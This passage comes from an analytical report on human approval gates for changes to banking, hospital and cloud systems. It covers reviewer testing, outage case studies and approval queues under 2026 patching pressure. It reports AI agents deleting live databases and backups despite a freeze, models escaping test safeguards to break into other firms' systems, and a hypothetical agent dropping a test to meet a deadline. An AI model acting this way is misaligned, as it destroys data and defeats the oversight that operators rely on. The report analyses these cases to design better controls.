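It is fairer to tell reviewers that the firm plants faults, without saying when. The firm should reveal each planted fault as soon as the reviewer has approved or rejected the change. Otherwise an engineer who catches one might spend the afternoon investigating an incident that never happened. A reviewer who missed the fault also learns most while she still remembers what she looked at.

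For each planted fault, the firm records the reviewer's decision, the reason given, the time spent and how many requests the reviewer had already handled that day. A rejection should count as a catch only if the reason matches the fault. The firm also needs to know how many good changes reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything stops every bad change but also blocks every good one.

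Planted faults should stay rare so that they do not make reviewers unusually alert. If 20 of the bank's 2,000 monthly changes are harmful, planting ten more each month raises the share of bad requests from 1% to about 1.5%. At that rate, the bank would need three months to plant 30.

Suppose reviewers catch 24 of the 30 planted faults. The catch rate is 80%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. At 80%, reviewers miss four of the 20 real harmful changes each month. Given the interval, the true number is probably between two and seven. That is precise enough to rule out a catch rate of 50%, at which reviewers would miss ten a month. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take 250 planted faults, or about two years at ten a month.

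Results for one person are much less precise. A reviewer who catches four out of five also has a rate of 80%, but her interval runs from 38% to 96%, so it would be unfair to discipline or reward her based on that rate. Comparing types of fault is more useful. If reviewers caught all 12 wrong limits but only 12 of 18 flaws in the logic, the bank could write more tests for the logic.

The bank should then compare the catch rate for planted faults with what happens to real changes. At a catch rate of 80%, reviewers should stop about 16 harmful changes a month and miss four. Suppose they stop 16, but staff later trace 12 failures to changes that reviewers approved. The real catch rate is then at most 16 out of 28, or 57%, because other failures may have gone unnoticed. The planted faults were easier to catch than the real ones, so the next set should resemble the 12 that reviewers missed.

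### What an auditor's sample shows

An auditor who samples changes for proof of independent approval is checking whether staff use the approval step, not how often reviewers catch bad changes. If she picks 25 of the month's 2,000 changes and all of them pass, she has fair evidence that staff use it.

She has learned little about whether reviewers catch bad changes. A reviewer who approves every request within eight seconds leaves the same 25 signatures as one who reads every line. If 1% of changes are harmful, there is also a 78% chance that a sample of 25 contains none.

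Auditors can go further by questioning the reviewer, reading her comments or repeating her review. They are supposed to consider whether she is competent, but a competent engineer can still be bored or tired. Devin (2026), in *Response To the Financial Stability Board Consultation On Sound Practices*, argued that an approval record alone should not count as evidence that anyone tested an AI system's output. He was writing in a personal capacity about business decisions, but his point applies equally to system changes. Asking the reviewer to note what she checked would help, provided she writes the note herself instead of having an agent draft it.

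A firm needs both the auditor's sample and planted faults. The sample shows whether changes go through the gate, and the planted faults show how often reviewers there catch a bad one. A team could catch 80% of planted faults while an administrator releases other changes without any review.

### What raises the catch rate

The clearest improvement comes from showing reviewers the right information. Hossain and colleagues compared four screens. The catch rate was 45% with a short description, 57% when the screen added the exact details of the action, and about 68% when it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done. The rate was 76% with a fourth screen, which held the same facts as the third but linked them into a statement of the action's overall effect, for example that an attachment contained data the user had said not to send.

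The last improvement may have been due to chance, since the adjusted 95% interval for the change in bad approvals ran from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. Reviewers took longer with the fourth screen than with the short description (a median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16) and approved fewer legitimate requests (86%, compared with 92%). When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the third screen and the same number with the fourth.

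Warnings aimed at particular cases may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six sets of advice. Some doctors also received a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who received neither, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show whether the reminder or the traffic light made the difference. At an approval gate, a red light could direct an engineer to the riskiest part of a change, but a mistaken green light might lead her to skip it.

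Feedback is promising, but its effect is harder to judge. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the rise.

Explaining an AI's advice has not reliably protected clinicians from its errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers. Citing sources can even make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues' doctors kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer,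 compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The doctors judged which answers had support, so some of the wrong answers they considered supported may have been more convincing anyway. Even so, an agent's well-referenced case for its own change is a poor reason to check the change less.

General training in AI doesn't solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an earlier trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors still did significantly worse than those who received sound advice. The course may have helped, but the trial couldn't measure this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

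Other ideas still need testing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests moving reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue, and barring people from approving output that benefits them. A bank that already plants faults could try rotation with half of its reviewers and compare the two halves' catch rates. The trial could take a long time, because reliably detecting even a large improvement, from 60% to 80%, would take about 80 planted faults in each half.

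## Failures with no gate, a bypassed gate and a gate that approved the fault

In experiments that measure how often reviewers catch faulty changes, the reviewer always sees the change, but real failures often begin before anyone reviews it. In several well-known outages, no independent reviewer looked at the change, and in one, a bank's board approved it on incomplete evidence. The best-documented cases involve no AI, but AI agents could cause similar failures. The AI cases are more recent, and the companies involved dispute some of them.

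These cases show how gates fail but not how often, because when a gate stops a bad change, there is no outage to investigate.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 it was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The US markets regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes what went wrong.

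The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 the company moved the code that made Power Peg stop once a customer's order was complete, and didn't retest the function.

A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody else checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

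On 1 August the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the new orders activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it received no signal to stop. In 45 minutes, the router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made things worse because those servers also went back to Power Peg.

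Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute during the failure. Less than a year later, its parent company combined with another trading firm.

The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the event. That seems right, as long as the check covered the servers. An approver who read only the new code would have found nothing wrong, because it worked wherever the technician installed it. A program that compared the code's fingerprint on every server would have been quicker than a second technician and less likely to miss a server.

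A staged release and internal error emails did not help either. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the orders that triggered the fault did not exist until 1 August, so the staged release couldn't reveal it. An internal system also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

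An automatic limit would have done more. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At the average rate these positions grew, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second, faster than any engineer could have reacted.

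The failed repair matters for agents too, because firms that approve rollbacks in advance assume the old version is safe. Knight's old version was safe only as long as nobody sent it the new orders. An agent with permission to roll back might have made the same mistake in seconds, and a tired engineer might have approved it. Rehearsing this rollback with the new orders would have revealed the problem.

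### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from attack. The update was a file describing attack methods, not a new version of the program.

CrowdStrike approved the file using automated checks that were also faulty. Its customers could choose to delay new versions of the program, but not files like this one. Even a hospital with an excellent change advisory board therefore could not refuse the update.

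Computers that received the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff went back to paper records, according to Healthcare Brew.

Digital Health Insights reports that a 2025 study from the University of California San Diego detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which it had data, or 34%. Some of the affected services were used directly in patient care. The count of disrupted services shows how widely one change can spread, but the study did not measure harm to patients.

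Estimates of the financial loss are rough. Digital Health Insights gives close to $2 billion for healthcare and $5 billion to $10 billion for Fortune 500 companies.

The hospital could have stopped the update at a human gate only if CrowdStrike had offered one. Even then, a hospital engineer would have had no practical way to judge a file of attack data, and would have felt pressure to accept it quickly because each file protects against current attacks. A person at CrowdStrike might also have missed the fault, since the automated checks had passed the file.

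A staged release would have worked much better. This fault crashed computers at once, so a release to 1% of them would have exposed it within minutes. A hospital that received the files two hours after other customers would have avoided the crash, but would have been open to new attacks for two hours longer. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

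The same gap could exist when a supplier's agent makes the change. A bank may require two signatures before its own agent changes a fraud rule, yet accept overnight updates from its fraud-software supplier without approving them. It can ask the supplier which changes arrive without the bank's approval and negotiate a delay for those that could stop payments.

### TSB's new banking platform, April 2018

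TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to run on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, it moved most of its services and customer data to a new platform built by SABIS, a subsidiary of TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell.

TSB's approval gate was its board, which had to agree before the move went ahead. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, explains why it fined TSB and describes the evidence the board relied on. Executives signed statements about whether the platform had met the bank's requirements. SABIS supplied a letter about its readiness that referred to confirmations from its most important suppliers.

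This evidence was weaker than it looked. The letter and the confirmations partly stated what the companies expected to do, and all but one came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests. TSB did not ask SABIS for an updated confirmation before the move. It had also changed which executives vouched for the tests, apparently without pointing this out to the board.

The most damaging gap was in testing. Around the end of February 2018, TSB cut back a test of its online and mobile banking running across its data centres at the same time. The people who decided this treated it as a purely technical matter and did not take it to the proper committee. They considered the risk that the test would disrupt live services, but not the risk of going without it.

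After the move, customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and then queued in branches where the systems were also slow. Some customers' data leaked. TSB could not go back to the Lloyds platform, so it had to repair the new one while customers were using it. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December, more than seven months after the move.

TSB received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress by April 2019. The Bank of England reports that two UK regulators fined it a further £48.65 million. One of them was the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks' safety and soundness. The PRA gave its reasons in its *Final Notice* (2022) and also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. The approval process at least meant that regulators could hold a person accountable, which they cannot do with an AI agent.

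The FCA found that the full test would probably have exposed the fault that made online and mobile banking unavailable. It would not have exposed the problems in branches and on the telephone, which had other causes. The unfinished tasks were written down before the board decided, so the board could have asked for them at the time.

The timetable made it harder to refuse. In September 2017 TSB decided it needed a new plan. Nine days later, before finishing that plan, it announced publicly that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. Testing fell behind again and ended only the day before the decision to go ahead. TSB maintained throughout that it would not move until it was ready, and nobody can prove that the announcement swayed the board, but experiments on reviewers leave out this kind of pressure.

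TSB had also put a few services on the new platform early, much like the first stage of a staged release. These services ran into problems, but TSB did not reassess whether SABIS could deliver the rest. Its audit also failed to make clear that the early services were technically simpler than the later ones, and so a poor guide to how those would go.

With agents, a similar failure could take minutes instead of months. Suppose a bank tells an agent to have a release ready by Friday, and the agent drops a slow test to finish in time. The approver then sees that every test has passed. She also needs a list, which the agent can't edit, of the tests the bank originally planned. Dropping a planned test loosens a control, so two people should approve that change before anyone considers the release.

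### An AWS service and the Kiro agent, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro, an AI coding agent, change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. For 13 hours, customers could not use a tool for tracking their cloud costs.

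Amazon's reply mainly disputed the cause of the interruption, which it said was "user error", specifically a misconfigured access role. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. Amazon described the interruption as extremely limited. It affected only AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

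The two accounts are mostly compatible on approval. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's claim that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. But the engineer had broader permissions than Amazon expected, according to the company's statement in The Decoder. A default request for authorisation offers little protection if the person who answers it set the agent's task and has more access than intended. GeekWire noted that the Financial Times had already included Amazon's "user error" defence in its original story.

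The agent's involvement matters, even though Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the system. A firm may tolerate excessive permissions for years because its engineers rarely use them, then give the same permissions to an agent that treats deletion as a reasonable way to fix a fault.

Amazon blamed a person, and its remedies included "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning that a colleague must now review access to live systems. A reviewer would have had a fair chance of stopping this change if the screen had shown the word "delete" beside the name of a live service. But she might still have clicked "accept", as most of Anthropic's testers did when they saw a clearly dangerous command. Denying the agent permission to delete live systems would have been more reliable.

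### Amazon's shop, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had several outages in the first week of March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. For about six hours on 5 March, many could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon attributed this outage at the time to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

The clearest account of who approved these changes comes from internal Amazon documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised. On 5 March someone released a change to the live system without using the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one of the causes of the 2 March failure.

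According to the documents, 120,000 orders were lost on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. If the figures are right, the change that skipped approval caused about 50 times as many lost orders as the incident that involved AI. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* also lists bypassed authorisation requirements among the causes of a longer run of incidents that began in the third quarter of 2025.

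How much AI contributed to that run is in dispute. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a 10 March meeting of Amazon engineers that mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a "trend of incidents" (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). The newspaper also found that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026).

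The newspaper also reported a new rule that would require a senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes.

Amazon rejected this account. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. In the one AI incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

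Both sides may be partly right about the rule. NDTV reported that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect customers, and that engineers working on them needed two people to review each change. That requirement applied whether or not AI had helped, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial. A separate rule for AI-assisted changes by junior engineers would contradict the denial, but the public evidence does not establish whether Amazon adopted one.

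A gate that blocked unapproved changes would have held the 5 March release until somebody reviewed it. Nobody can know whether the reviewer would have found the fault.

### When a person passes on an AI's mistake

Amazon's account, which it offered in defence of its AI tools, shows a weakness in human oversight. The tool did not need access to the live system for its mistake to reach customers, because an engineer acted on its bad advice.

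Many of the controls described earlier would miss this. A separate identity for the agent would not help, because the log would show an ordinary change by a trusted employee. A rule that sends AI-written code to a senior engineer would not apply, because the AI wrote no code.

The same thing could easily happen in a hospital. Suppose a technician asks an AI assistant which concentration of a painkiller the wards use. The assistant takes the answer from a guideline that the hospital withdrew two years ago, and the technician types it into the drug library for the infusion pumps. A pharmacist must approve the new library. If she checks the value by asking the same assistant, she will probably get the same wrong answer, and her approval will rest on the same withdrawn guideline as the technician's entry.

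The hospital could require the request to include the source of each value, with a link to the original document and its date. The pharmacist would then open the guideline instead of asking the assistant. The hospital should also remove withdrawn guidelines from the material the assistant can search, which would prevent the error for everyone who asks.

Approval rules are safer when they depend on what a change could do rather than on who wrote it. People forget that they asked an AI for advice, or don't think it worth mentioning. If every change to a dose limit needs a pharmacist's approval, nobody has to remember or report that an AI was involved.

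### Two deleted databases

In two incidents at small software businesses, AI agents had access to live data with no approval gate. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for building software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but it did not block the agent.

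The second business was PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups with a single request to its cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, puts the outage at 30 hours.

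Nobody approved either deletion. A person watching PocketOS's agent could hardly have read the request in nine seconds, let alone stopped it, so human review would have helped only if a gate had held the request before it ran. Even without a gate, backups that the agent had no permission to delete would have limited the damage.

### Banks, insurers and hospitals

Little has been published about similar incidents in finance and healthcare. There appears to be no well-documented case from 2026 in which an agent's change at a bank, insurer, hospital or one of their suppliers caused an outage or injured a patient.

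This is weak evidence that agents are safe there. Firms seldom publish the causes of small outages. The EU's form for reporting major ones lists change management among the detailed root causes, but has no separate category for changes made by AI agents. In hospitals, ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors and malfunctions only in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Firms may also have avoided incidents by giving agents little access to live systems.

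Broader counts may include some of these failures. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, so it has an interest in a high number. Not every outage connected to AI should count, either. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) links some of the outages of November 2026 to patches for flaws that AI had found, which is different from an agent changing the system.

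In November 2026, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their internal agents in response to incidents at technology firms. In those incidents, experimental OpenAI models escaped their test safeguards and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and elsewhere.

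Sources told Reuters that the banks are separating agents from critical systems, denying them access to passwords and limiting how long they can work. Some are also planning how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. Most of these measures restrict what an agent can do and would work even if a reviewer approved the wrong thing.

### The cases compared

The table sorts the cases by how the gate failed. A control is mostly hindsight if the firm could have chosen it only by already knowing about the particular fault.

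| Type of failure | Case | Control that would have limited the harm | Is this hindsight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | Knight Capital, 2012 | A check of the code on all eight servers, and a position limit that blocks orders | Mostly not. US rules already required automatic limits |
| No gate | PocketOS, 2026 | Backups that the agent cannot delete | No. This is ordinary practice for any important database |
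| Change outside the customer's gate | CrowdStrike, 2024 | A staged release by the supplier | Partly. CrowdStrike had a reason to send protection quickly, but the risk of a faulty file was foreseeable |
| Gate that approved the fault | TSB, 2018 | The full data-centre test, and a list of unfinished work for the board | Partly. The list existed, but the test would have found only some of the faults |
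| Bypassed gate | AWS and Kiro, 2025 | Narrower permissions, with no right to delete live systems | Mostly not, although Amazon did not know how broad the permissions were |
| Bypassed gate | Replit, 2025 | A freeze that the release system enforces | No |
| Bypassed gate | Amazon's shop, 5 March 2026 | A pipeline that rejects unapproved changes | Partly. A reviewer might have approved the fault |
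| Person who passed on an AI's mistake | Amazon's shop, the AI incident of March 2026 | A check against a current source, and limits on how far one error can spread | Mostly for the source, since the engineer may have had no reason to doubt the advice. Not for the limits |

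## What waiting for approval costs

An approval gate delays good changes along with bad ones. If 1% of a bank's changes are harmful, reviewers hold up 99 sound changes for each harmful one they might stop. The delay hardly matters for a new colour scheme in a banking app, but delaying a security patch leaves a hole open until the bank installs it.

Firms tend to notice the harm from a delayed change less than the harm from a bad one. After an outage, investigators look for the change that caused it and the person who approved it, but after a break-in they may never ask how long the patch that would have prevented it waited for approval.

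### Whether approval boards make changes safer

Many change advisory boards meet only once a week, so a change can wait days for a decision. The delay would be worthwhile if boards prevented enough failures. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) analysed over a million changes that 23 financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

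These figures don't prove that boards are useless. A high approval rate means little by itself, as with individual reviewers. Major changes are also riskier to begin with, and more of them might have failed without the board's questions. But a board that never rejects a change can help only by improving it before the vote or rescheduling it. The FCA suggested that many boards work more like "flight control" than a check on quality.

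Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures. This may be partly because they had newer technology, which the FCA also linked to fewer failures. But firms that used DevOps methods for more of their work had a slightly higher failure rate, even though these methods, which bring developers and operations staff together, often speed up releases. The FCA thought the sample too small to draw a conclusion from this.

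The other main study comes from DORA, a software research programme at Google Cloud unrelated to EU DORA. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) surveyed people who work in software and found that they were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. Low performance partly means releasing slowly, so a slow approval process almost guarantees some of this result. More telling, DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

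DORA also found support for one way extra approvals could cause failures. When approval is slow, teams release their work in larger batches. Suppose each of ten changes has a 1% chance of a fault. If the team releases them together, the release has nearly a 10% chance of containing a fault, and if it does, engineers have ten changes to investigate instead of one. A reviewer can still read related changes together, as long as the team releases them one at a time.

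Both studies found correlations in data from before firms used AI agents. Failed releases may also have led to more approvals, since DORA noted that organisations often respond to failures by adding them. Troubled firms could therefore have more approval boards even if the boards were helping. Neither study is an argument against independent review. DORA accepted that no one person should control a change from start to finish, and recommended that a colleague on the same team approve each change, backed by automated tests and limits.

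DORA's 2025 report on AI-assisted software development, based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, found that greater use of AI went with faster delivery but also with more failed changes and unplanned repairs. This is another correlation, and it mostly concerns people who use AI to help them write software, not agents that alter live systems. If the pattern holds for agents, reviewers will receive more changes and a larger share will be faulty, so review will be more necessary but reviewers will have less time for each change.

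### How a queue forms

Suppose a bank has five reviewers who take an average of 20 minutes per request. Together they can handle 15 requests an hour, or 120 in an eight-hour day. Even on days when fewer than 120 arrive, some may wait a long time, because requests arrive at random. Reviewers are idle at some times and overloaded at others, and they can't save idle time for later.

The Erlang C formula, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges, gives the average wait before a review starts:

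**W = C / (m − a)**

Here C is the chance that all five reviewers are busy when a request arrives, m is the number of requests they can handle in an hour, and a is the number that arrive in an hour. At 60 requests a day, a is 7.5, the spare capacity (m − a) is also 7.5 requests an hour, and C is 13%, so the average wait is 0.13 / 7.5 hours, or about one minute. At 110 requests a day, C rises to 80% and the spare capacity falls to 1.25 requests an hour, so the average wait is 0.8 / 1.25 hours, or about 38 minutes.

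| Requests per day | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 | 75% | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 83% | 15 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 38 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

These long-run averages assume that the length of reviews varies at random and that unfinished requests carry over to the next day. Agents could make the waits longer by filing requests in bursts. If an agent files 40 requests at 09:00 and each review takes exactly 20 minutes, the last review doesn't start until 11:20, even if no other requests arrive.

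Reviewers can shorten the queue most quickly by reading less of each request. If the reviewers facing 110 requests a day cut each review from 20 minutes to 15, the average wait falls from 38 minutes to about three. If the shorter reviews also lower the catch rate from 60% to 45%, and 1% of requests are harmful, the team will miss about 12 of the 22 harmful requests it receives in a month of 20 working days, instead of nine. Their manager will see the shorter wait almost immediately, but a chart of waiting times won't show the three extra misses. Tired reviewers may also speed up without deciding to, so a firm that sets a target for waiting time should measure the catch rate too.

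The bank has safer ways to shorten the queue. Adding a sixth reviewer would cut the average wait to about six minutes without shortening any review. The bank could also approve some routine types of change in advance. If that removed 20 of the 110 daily requests, the wait would return to seven minutes with the original five reviewers.

Reviewing urgent requests first has an even smaller downside. If 11 of the 110 requests are urgent and go to the front of the queue, they wait about four minutes on average, and the wait for the others rises only from 38 minutes to 42. This works only while few requests are marked urgent, so agents shouldn't be able to mark their own.

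### The rush to patch in 2026

Security patches are now the hardest changes for approval queues to handle, because AI finds software flaws much faster than people did. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that by 22 May Anthropic claimed to have identified 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software with a single model. Many such findings turn out to be harmless or wrong, but firms told the FCA in a 2026 review that the genuine flaws left after expert screening can still put considerable pressure on engineers and change management.

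Waiting to install a released patch has also become riskier. An attacker can compare the old version of a program with the patched one to find the flaw, then attack organisations that haven't installed the patch. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Google reported in November that attackers were using AI for this.

But a hurried patch can stop a bank's payments. In his letter of 9 July, Bailey warned that patching much faster and more often would increase the risk of "errors, outages, and disruption across interconnected systems", even without an attack. He told firms to plan for this pace to last. Emergency approval is therefore a poor long-term solution, because a route that firms use every day will soon have the same queues as the normal one, with fewer checks.

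Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, had described the same conflict in April. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises institutions to test and install suppliers' patches faster and to "streamline change management and testing practices to support frequent updates", but acknowledges that frequent patching can cause outages. Because OSFI also asks for appropriate human oversight of high-impact decisions, "streamline" is better read as advice to remove delays in review than as permission to drop approvals.

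In the UK, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England chairs jointly with the trade body UK Finance, issued guidance in June. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports that firms may need to cut the time to fix flaws from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours, while weighing the effect on services. According to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026), the group also wants firms to state how much disruption they will accept in return for faster fixes. Such a statement helps the approver, who otherwise has to decide herself whether fixing a flaw is worth, say, an hour without mobile banking, and may be blamed either way.

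The same few specialists often have to find the flaws, test the patches and answer the supervisor's questions. The European Central Bank asked large banks for action plans by 31 October and, according to Linklaters, also wants them to review the change-management terms in their supplier contracts. AFME, which lobbies for banks in Europe, has asked the central bank to postpone inspections and security tests because they "compete directly for specialist time and attention". This conflict over staff time is real, though AFME's members would welcome fewer inspections anyway.

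### A three-day deadline for the worst flaws

The most precise response came from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which on 10 June ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous security flaws quickly and let them defer the rest (CISA, 2026). To decide which flaws to fix first, agencies ask whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them total control of the system.

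CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. But a CISA official quoted by AFCEA, a defence technology association, said that meeting three of the criteria was enough. Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the order, to start meeting the deadlines.

The order doesn't bind private banks or hospitals, but it will affect some of their suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date. A cloud company that patches faster for its government customers may well do the same for its bank customers, whether or not the banks' own approvers are ready.

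CISA's approach would make the reviewer's job manageable if its early figures hold elsewhere. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. If a bank with 2,000 known flaws had the same mix, 20 would be urgent. At 20 minutes each, one person could review the patches for those 20 in under seven hours.

This may not be so easy, for two reasons. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, wrote on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that over a hundred agencies could meet them. Firms also told the FCA that AI can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, so a flaw that looks safe to defer on its own may be the missing step. Firms therefore need to reassess deferred flaws when they find new ones nearby.

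Approval is probably only a small part of the current delay. The median time to fully fix a flaw on CISA's list was 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon data cited by CISA officials. An approval board that meets weekly adds three and a half days on average, so organisations must spend most of the 43 days on other work, such as finding the affected systems, testing the patch and installing it. Under a three-day deadline, though, the average wait for the board would by itself exceed the time allowed.

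Even after a patch is installed, an attacker who broke in earlier may still be inside the system. *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) quotes CISA's warning that "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor." For the most urgent flaws, agencies must therefore also check for intruders. A bank that approves a patch after a long wait should do the same.

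### The outages of November 2026

In November a series of outages hit large US organisations within a week. Because firms everywhere were rushing to install patches, many people suspected a connection. The table lists the causes that the organisations and officials named, mostly as Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported them.

| Organisation | What happened | Cause given | Did an official or the company blame security patching? |
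|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and workplace tools failed worldwide on 11 or 12 November (reports differ) | A "latent defect" in a network fix that it began installing in the summer, and a failure during a server upgrade | No. Microsoft did not explain what the fix was for |
| Federal Aviation Administration | All US departures stopped for over four hours on 13 November | A malfunction in its network | No |
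| JPMorgan Chase | Payments and online banking slowed on 16 November | A software bug in a hardware system on its own premises | No |
| Apple | Its music service and app store failed on 17 November | An internal update | No |
| National Security Agency | A classified network went offline on 17 November | "Scheduled routine maintenance", according to the agency | Yes. The director of national intelligence blamed patching |

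The outage most clearly linked to patching was at the National Security Agency. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and authorities called for urgent updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching and that this was what had happened at the agency. His account is compatible with the agency's, since staff often install patches during scheduled maintenance. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report that the PHP work caused limited outages and delays elsewhere.

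The evidence doesn't support blaming patches for the whole series of outages. The government and the companies said they had no sign that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as the cause of its own.

During JPMorgan Chase's outage, customers of other banks had trouble sending money to people with Chase accounts, even though their own banks' systems were working, according to Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*. A bank that counts only its own customers' losses will therefore underestimate the cost of a faulty patch.

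Slower approval would not necessarily have prevented these outages. None of the organisations publicly explained who approved the changes or how long the review took. Microsoft's defect had been in place for months before it caused the failure, so another week of waiting for approval would have helped only if someone had used the time to run a test that exposed the defect.

### Patching a device that a patient is using

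A bank can often patch its own server as soon as an engineer approves the change, but a hospital usually can't patch an infusion pump until the pump's maker has checked that the patch doesn't interfere with dosing.

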